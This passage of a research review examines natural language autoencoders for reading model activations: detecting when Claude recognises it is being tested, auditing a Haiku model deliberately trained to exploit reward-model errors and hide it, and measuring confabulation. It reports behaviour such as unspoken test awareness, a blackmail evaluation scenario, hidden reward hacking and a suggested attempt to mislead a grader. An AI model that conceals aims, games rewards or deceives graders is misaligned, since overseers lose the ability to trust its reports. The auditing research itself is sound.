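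For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses and generated a description of the activation at each one. Another model judged whether each description referred to an evaluation, and they flagged the transcript if at least one of the 50 did. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic judge 97% of the time.

This method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took that rate as a rough noise level and looked for evaluations where the method flagged more than 5% of transcripts. They found 10 among the 16 they tried, and in 7 of those 10 the model never said that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the method flagged 16% of transcripts in a test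 of destructive actions while coding, 26% in SWE-bench Verified (a set of software problems), and less than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model interpreted a situation as a test, so the researchers varied conditions that should make that interpretation more or less likely and checked whether the measure changed with them.

| Manipulation | What they did | Result |
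|---|---|---|
| Tests and real use | Compared evaluations with transcripts of real use | Low on real use, above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations |
| Steering | Added or subtracted a vector for being tested, on six evaluations | Rose when they added it and fell when they subtracted it, on all six |
| Realism | Rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use | Equal or lower on all 11, though several differences were within the noise |

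The measure clearly responds to something that separates tests from real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this could be the prompts' artificial wording or the benchmark format, rather than a belief that a test is under way. The comparisons with real use and with rewritten prompts can't rule this out, because the wording differed in both. Steering is more specific, since the researchers derived the vector from a prompt that said the model was being tested. But any verbalizer that can read a concept added to an activation should mention testing after steering, whether or not the concept was there before.

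The rate also depends heavily on the number of tokens. Suppose each description has a 1% chance of referring to a test, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten tokens (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 39% with 50 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A rate of 26% therefore doesn't mean that the model was 26% sure of being tested, or that it recognised a test in 26% of cases.

The NLA measure can miss clear cases too. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it, and it has the means to blackmail him. The model said it suspected a test more often than the measure detected that suspicion. The statement took up only a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so the 50 randomly chosen tokens often didn't include it, and even descriptions of tokens next to the statement didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure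 to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

A simpler alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. The researchers prefer the NLA because the model might lie or might work out the answer only when asked. They speculate that the verbalizer is less able to add inferences because it receives one activation instead of the whole transcript.

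### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

In the audits of Claude, nobody knew the correct answer in advance. For a test with a known cause, Anthropic reused a model from earlier auditing experiments, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 deliberately trained to have a hidden aim. The model had learned from invented documents about a fictitious study of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. The study listed 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

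The auditor was another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the target and use various tools. It won if it discovered that the target knew it was exploiting the errors of reward models. Anthropic gives the win rates without access to training data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the other conditions:

| Training data the auditor could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
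|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% | 12–15% |
| All of it | Lower | Higher |
| Pretraining data only | Better than with all of it | No improvement |

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help under any condition. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models. The auditor did well with only the pretraining data because it found the invented documents there almost at once. When it also had the later training data, it mostly searched that instead.

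The result without training data is the most interesting, because a real audit might have no suspicious documents to find. The auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA mainly helped it connect an odd habit it had already seen to the common cause, and didn't help it find significantly more of these habits.

The choice of layer and the grading rules also helped the NLA. The researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors. NLAs trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the network did not mention reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use. The researchers also extended the earlier grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, so a description that mentioned known reward-model errors could count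 towards a win.

The verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights contained traces of the invented study. Its mentions of the study might have come from those weights rather than from the activation, just as some earlier explainers described made-up people from biographies only they had seen. This may not matter to an auditor who wants any clue about the model, but it does matter for the claim that the text describes an activation. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate the two possibilities.

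### A simpler way to train activation oracles

If training an NLA teaches a general skill in reading activations, its verbalizer should also be a good starting point for an activation oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by teaching verbalizers for Opus 4.6 to answer questions about activations. For comparison, they first trained other copies on a much simpler task, reproducing up to 50 of the tokens before the activation. Karvonen and colleagues had used a similar task for their oracles.

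Both kinds of preparation worked better than training on the questions from the start, but the simpler one was often as good as the NLA's and took less compute. More reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, and a verbalizer that had completed only the warm start sometimes made a better oracle than one with the full training. Training for reconstruction seems to do little for question answering, even if it improves the descriptions. With the simpler preparation, some oracles ignored the question in one test and repeated the preceding text after two or three million training examples.

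### Tests on open models

Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for several open models so others could test the method. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announced a public website and interface for two of the NLAs. They also fed features from a sparse autoencoder to the verbalizer instead of activations. They found some of the resulting labels passable but describe the trial as very unscientific.

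Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark tested NLAs for four models more systematically in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They first checked whether descriptions follow arithmetic on activations. For example, they added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the one for "man", which should give something close to the activation for "queen". The expected word appeared in 80% to 87% of descriptions, and the subtracted word almost never did. Results were similar when they kept only cases where the description of the third word alone never mentioned the answer. The verbalizers had never been trained on sums of activations, so this is good independent evidence that the text depends on the vector's direction in a regular way.

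To find what fine-tuning had changed in a model, they then gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same neutral prompt, subtracted one activation from the other and had the NLA describe the difference. For most models that had learned to keep a word secret, the word appeared in at least some descriptions. One of the words, "book", appeared for nearly every model, so finding it was weak evidence that a model had learned to keep it secret.

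A harder test used three models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. An auditing agent had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning, and a grader scored its answers from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 2.67 with an NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with activation difference lens, a method that needs no training. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. The NLA's descriptions usually began with the genre and format of a text and mentioned finance only in passing, so the agent often mistook the format for the main finding. Opus's summaries have much the same emphasis.

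An NLA can often describe fine-tuned versions of its target model without being retrained. Reconstruction remained good for lightly modified versions of three of the models, but got clearly worse for Llama 3.3 70B. The original NLA was unusable for a version of Qwen that had been further trained extensively on code.

Bazzani and Mossing developed tests that are closer to auditing. They are not independent, since one works at Anthropic and the other was in its fellowship programme. In one test, Qwen3 8B had to guess the age or native language of a text's writer, or the period in which the text was written. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. Earlier explainers had not outperformed the original text in this comparison. The result suggests that the descriptions bring out information that Qwen encodes but can't easily report.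 However, the information must still be in the text, and Claude Opus 4.8 inferred it from the text much more accurately than Qwen did.

Another test used multiple-choice questions that Qwen had answered wrongly when given a misleading hint. A judge read the NLA's description and estimated whether the hint had caused the mistake, which the researchers had checked by asking again without the hint. Scores rose during the first 100 training steps and then stopped improving, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. The researchers suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They also cite an experiment in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

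Scores on two other tests rose early in training and then fell, even though the reconstructions kept getting better. One test was about when a book was written. In the other, Qwen had to answer a maths problem immediately, and a judge checked whether the description named a plausible method of solving it. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the scores fell because the verbalizer replaced details useful to an auditor with details that helped the reconstructor more.

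## False statements in text that rebuilds activations well

NLA training rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, whether or not its statements are true. A confident false statement is called a confabulation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen had read a text stating that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text mentioned someone's real name, but it gave three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

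The case for trusting a description with a high FVE runs as follows:

1. The reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the description alone.
2. The description therefore carries information about the activation.
3. What the description states is therefore true of the activation.

Text can carry information even when its statements are false, so the last step doesn't follow. Suppose again that a model produces the activation (1, 0) for texts about cows and (0, 1) for texts about boats. If the verbalizer always wrote "a text about sheep" for the cow texts and "a text about trains" for the boat texts, the reconstructor could learn to turn "sheep" into (1, 0) and "trains" into (0, 1). The FVE would then be 1 even though every description was false.

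Real NLAs are unlikely to swap words this neatly, since both models start with an ordinary understanding of English. Wrong words that are close to the right ones are a more realistic problem. "Sheep" is close in meaning to "cows", so even a reconstructor that interpreted the word in its ordinary sense would produce roughly the right activation. Two of the invented surnames in the example end in "-ell", like Grizzell, so they may also preserve part of what the activation encoded.

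### How often the statements are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each description's claims against the text. Haiku sometimes misjudged a claim but was generally reliable. Broad claims were true much more often than specific ones.

| Type of claim | Example | True of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
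| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | A supposed quotation from the text | 24% |

Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention.

The researchers generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the descriptions of the earlier tokens. True claims recurred more often than false ones, so a claim that recurs is more reliable. However, the ten descriptions aren't independent, because neighbouring activations are similar and a verbalizer that tends to make a certain mistake may make it every time.

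The researchers also tried using the reconstructor to check facts, by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to determine whether a given claim was true. Deleting a false claim that was related to the text also raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one, as expected if related false claims carry information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which audits 1,517 claims from an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B, describes such wording as grounded but false, meaning that the reconstruction depends on the wording even though its content is untrue.

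All these rates are for claims about the input text, because no one could check any others. They don't measure how often an NLA is right about a model's plans or beliefs, which an auditor most wants to know.

Lek and colleagues applied a stricter standard to the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. A language model counted each claim in their descriptions as supported only if it could quote evidence from the text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Some of these may not be errors, since a correct report of what the open model predicts will come next might have no support in the text so far. Yet the descriptions were informative enough that the same language model, given only a description and ten possible continuations of the text, picked the real one 97% to 99% of the time.

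It is less clear whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose. An index combining the two had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with the FVE. The two teams used different models and different judges, so each result may be right for the models it covers.

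### How little one false claim matters to the reconstructor

Denamganaï tested the reconstructor of Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5 7B with edited descriptions. Another model rewrote each description so that one claim was false about the conversation. The reconstructor then built an activation from each version, and Denamganaï compared which was closer to the original activation.

The unedited description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is statistically compatible with the 50% expected by chance. Changing one token rotated the rebuilt activation by about 1.6 degrees, while the NLA's ordinary error was 22 degrees. The rotation was almost at right angles to that error, so it hardly changed the distance to the original activation.

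The experiment assumes the unedited description is true, which is doubtful. Lek and colleagues found that about 93% of this NLA's claims were unsupported or contradicted, so many of the edits may have replaced one false claim with another. The result is good evidence that the reconstructor barely responds to a single changed claim, but weaker evidence that it can't distinguish true claims from false ones.

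### Changing the warm start

Researchers outside Anthropic tested how much an NLA's final descriptions depend on the summaries Claude writes for the warm start. They used Anthropic's code to train several NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, each with different summaries. Lek and colleagues cite the work as showing that NLAs can reconstruct activations about equally well while differing in how plausible their descriptions are.

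In the first experiment, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence. Training for reconstruction then removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, about 12% of the run.

In the second, they asked Claude to express a love of Carthage in the summaries, for instance by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. These references were only slightly harder to remove. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. The researchers note that descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so praise of Carthage took up space that the verbalizer could use for text that helped the reconstructor.

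Training for reconstruction therefore removes text that carries no information about the activation, but a false statement can survive if it varies with the input. In the third experiment, Claude picked out the important features of each text and then wrote something related to them but false. For a notice about a workshop on Latin American textile art, it claimed the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. It still quoted the last word of the text correctly, as it almost always did.

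The researchers compared the resulting NLA with a control trained on ordinary summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts and gave partial credit for partly true claims.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
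| Claims true of the text after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries reached almost the same FVE as the control, although 99.3% of its claims were false. The control made about ten times as many true claims, but readers could not infer this difference from the FVEs. The control also became less truthful as its reconstructions improved, consistent with the trend Lek and colleagues found.

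A claim that is false of the text could still be true of the activation, for example if Qwen had represented the text incorrectly. The researchers therefore avoid calling such claims lies. But an error by Qwen is unlikely to explain the false claims in the third experiment, because the NLA learned to make them from details Claude had made up, not from anything Qwen had computed.

### Two hypotheses about how false text can work

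One hypothesis is that the few true statements account for most of the reconstruction quality. Descriptions in this experiment typically had three paragraphs, the last about the final token. Earlier work had found that removing that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affected it. An NLA trained on summaries that contained only the last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67.

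The other hypothesis is that the false statements follow a pattern that the reconstructor learns to use. Claude may have invented different things for different kinds of text, so an invented detail about fishing villages could indicate a text about crafts.

A preliminary experiment on Qwen3.6 27B gives the second hypothesis some support. A language model judged about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions to be unsupported by the text. Replacing them with others of the same kind, such as "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment", still lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, compared with 0.072 for replacing the general statements about topic and style. But some of the replaced quotations may have correctly quoted the final words, in which case the drop would partly support the first hypothesis. Both hypotheses could be true, and the experiments don't show how much each explains.

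The warm-start results come from one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number Anthropic used for the same model. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. Better models may therefore confabulate less, but the comparison gives no reason to trust a high FVE.

### Can a description reveal how a model reached its answer?

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person can follow it. When a model answers immediately, any reasoning stays in its activations. Another group of researchers tested whether NLAs can reveal that reasoning. They gave three open models about 900 problems from school mathematics competitions, told the models to answer immediately, and generated a description of the activation at the last token before the answer.

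One of the clearest successes came from asking Gemma 3 27B for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with some irrelevant text. Such cases were uncommon. Even on the 123 easiest problems, descriptions often included the answer among several other numbers, with nothing to single it out, and rarely contained a coherent series of steps.

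Only 3% of Gemma's 763 wrong answers had a description that even ambiguously suggested what had gone wrong. In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a kind of composite number, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the researchers removed this idea from the description and steered Gemma with the difference, it gave the correct answer.

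Two controls weaken even this example. Claude Opus 4.7 could easily guess the mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone. When the researchers tried the same kind of steering on 65 problems, it corrected 11 answers, while steering with a vector made for a different problem corrected 10. Disturbing the activation seems to have been enough to correct the answers, so the corrections don't show that the descriptions had identified the mistakes.

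The researchers couldn't rule out that a verbalizer recovers a rough idea of the problem and the answer, then invents steps to connect them. This would also make the reasoning in its text look better when the model was right, because sensible steps are easier to invent for a correct answer than for a wrong one.

### Influences without effects

A description can truthfully mention something that might have influenced a model without revealing whether it did. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tested this with NLAs for a Qwen model and a Gemma model. Each model answered survey questions with and without an added influence, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. Sood counted a model as swayed if the influence changed its answer to the suggested one.

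A simple classifier then predicted three facts from the words of each description. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.992 for the model's answer and 0.814 for the direction of the influence, but only 0.601 for whether the influence had changed the answer.

The table shows how well Qwen's being swayed could be predicted from three sources.

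| Source | A person's stated preference | What most people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| Qwen's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| Activation, with a linear probe | 0.683 | 0.859 |

The descriptions were no more useful than the answer alone. The probe did better, so the activations contained relevant information that the descriptions left out or the classifier couldn't find in their wording. This differs from Bazzani and Mossing's suggestion that an activation may contain little information about what a model would have done with another prompt. But the probe had trained on this exact task and may have learned which kinds of question make Qwen easy to sway.

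On a different dataset of stated opinions, the descriptions scored 0.829 to 0.920. Sood thinks the classifier's task was easier there because the dataset had only 32 distinct claims and the models were swayed in 47% of cases.

Sood also tested whether training rewards the verbalizer for reporting the opinion's effect on the model. Adding a true sentence about whether the opinion had swayed the model was no better for reconstruction than adding a false one, and both did more damage than an unrelated sentence.

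Another of Sood's tests gives reason for caution about using language models as judges. Sood added a unique word to every description of a swayed case, then asked a judge to pick the swayed case from each pair. The judge could have scored perfectly by noticing the word, but it was right 43% of the time for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma. The accuracy rates for NLA claims also rely on language models as judges, although comparing a claim with a text is probably easier.

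### Rewarding true statements

The most direct remedy is to check claims during training. In the preliminary experiment on Qwen3.6 27B, the researcher added a reward for the share of names and numbers in a description that also appeared in the input text. If a description mentions Jake and 17 but only Jake is in the text, the share is 0.5. Over 800 steps, the average share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. The reward is based only on exact matches, so a verbalizer could increase it by copying names from the text and still make false claims about them.

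Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to reward true claims and penalize false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, since a vague claim is less likely to be false. So they added the reward only for the last 50 steps. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear drawback was that the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts the researchers added by steering.

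Lek and colleagues instead change what counts as a good reconstruction. The standard reward can stay the same even when a description adds real information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" halves the possibilities by ruling out the last two. But the remaining two average to zero, so any guess of length 1 still has an average squared error of 2, the same as without the description, and the verbalizer gets no extra reward.

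In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" lets the reconstructor pick the right one, so using that word is rewarded. The table gives the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted.

| Target model | Standard reward | Flow-NLA |
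|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for predicting facts about the text and the model's behaviour. Most claims were still unsupported, which is unsurprising because Flow-NLA doesn't check them either.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a two-stage method. A model first converts the activation into text, which people can inspect before it is used to answer questions. Denamganaï suggests rewarding NLAs for distinguishing a true description from a similar false one.

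Checking claims against the input can teach a verbalizer not to invent names, but it provides no correct answers about a model's motives, and better training can't remove this limit. Descriptions could therefore become more convincing without becoming more accurate about things nobody can check.

### What a reader can conclude

A theme that recurs across neighbouring tokens is the most trustworthy part of a description. Readers should check names, numbers and quotations against the original text, because many are likely to be missing from it. Claims about what the model intends or believes have no known accuracy rate, and the figures for themes and details can't be assumed to apply to them. If a description doesn't mention an influence, that is only weak evidence that the influence had no effect, since descriptions often omit such effects even when a probe can detect signs of them.

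Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely accept these limits. They recommend reading descriptions for their themes and using them to form hypotheses that other methods can then test. They argue this is valuable because auditors often start with only a vague suspicion. When Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, for example, it would have been hard to think of asking whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. They also consider an unprompted mention stronger evidence than an answer to a leading question, because the question can suggest the answer.

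This defence works well when a second method is available, as it was when Anthropic found the mistranslated training examples. It is weaker for claims about motives, such as the suggestion that Claude Mythos Preview meant to mislead a grader. False leads can also misdirect an investigation. Blasi Núñez and colleagues' auditing agent, for example, often mistook remarks about a text's format for the main finding.
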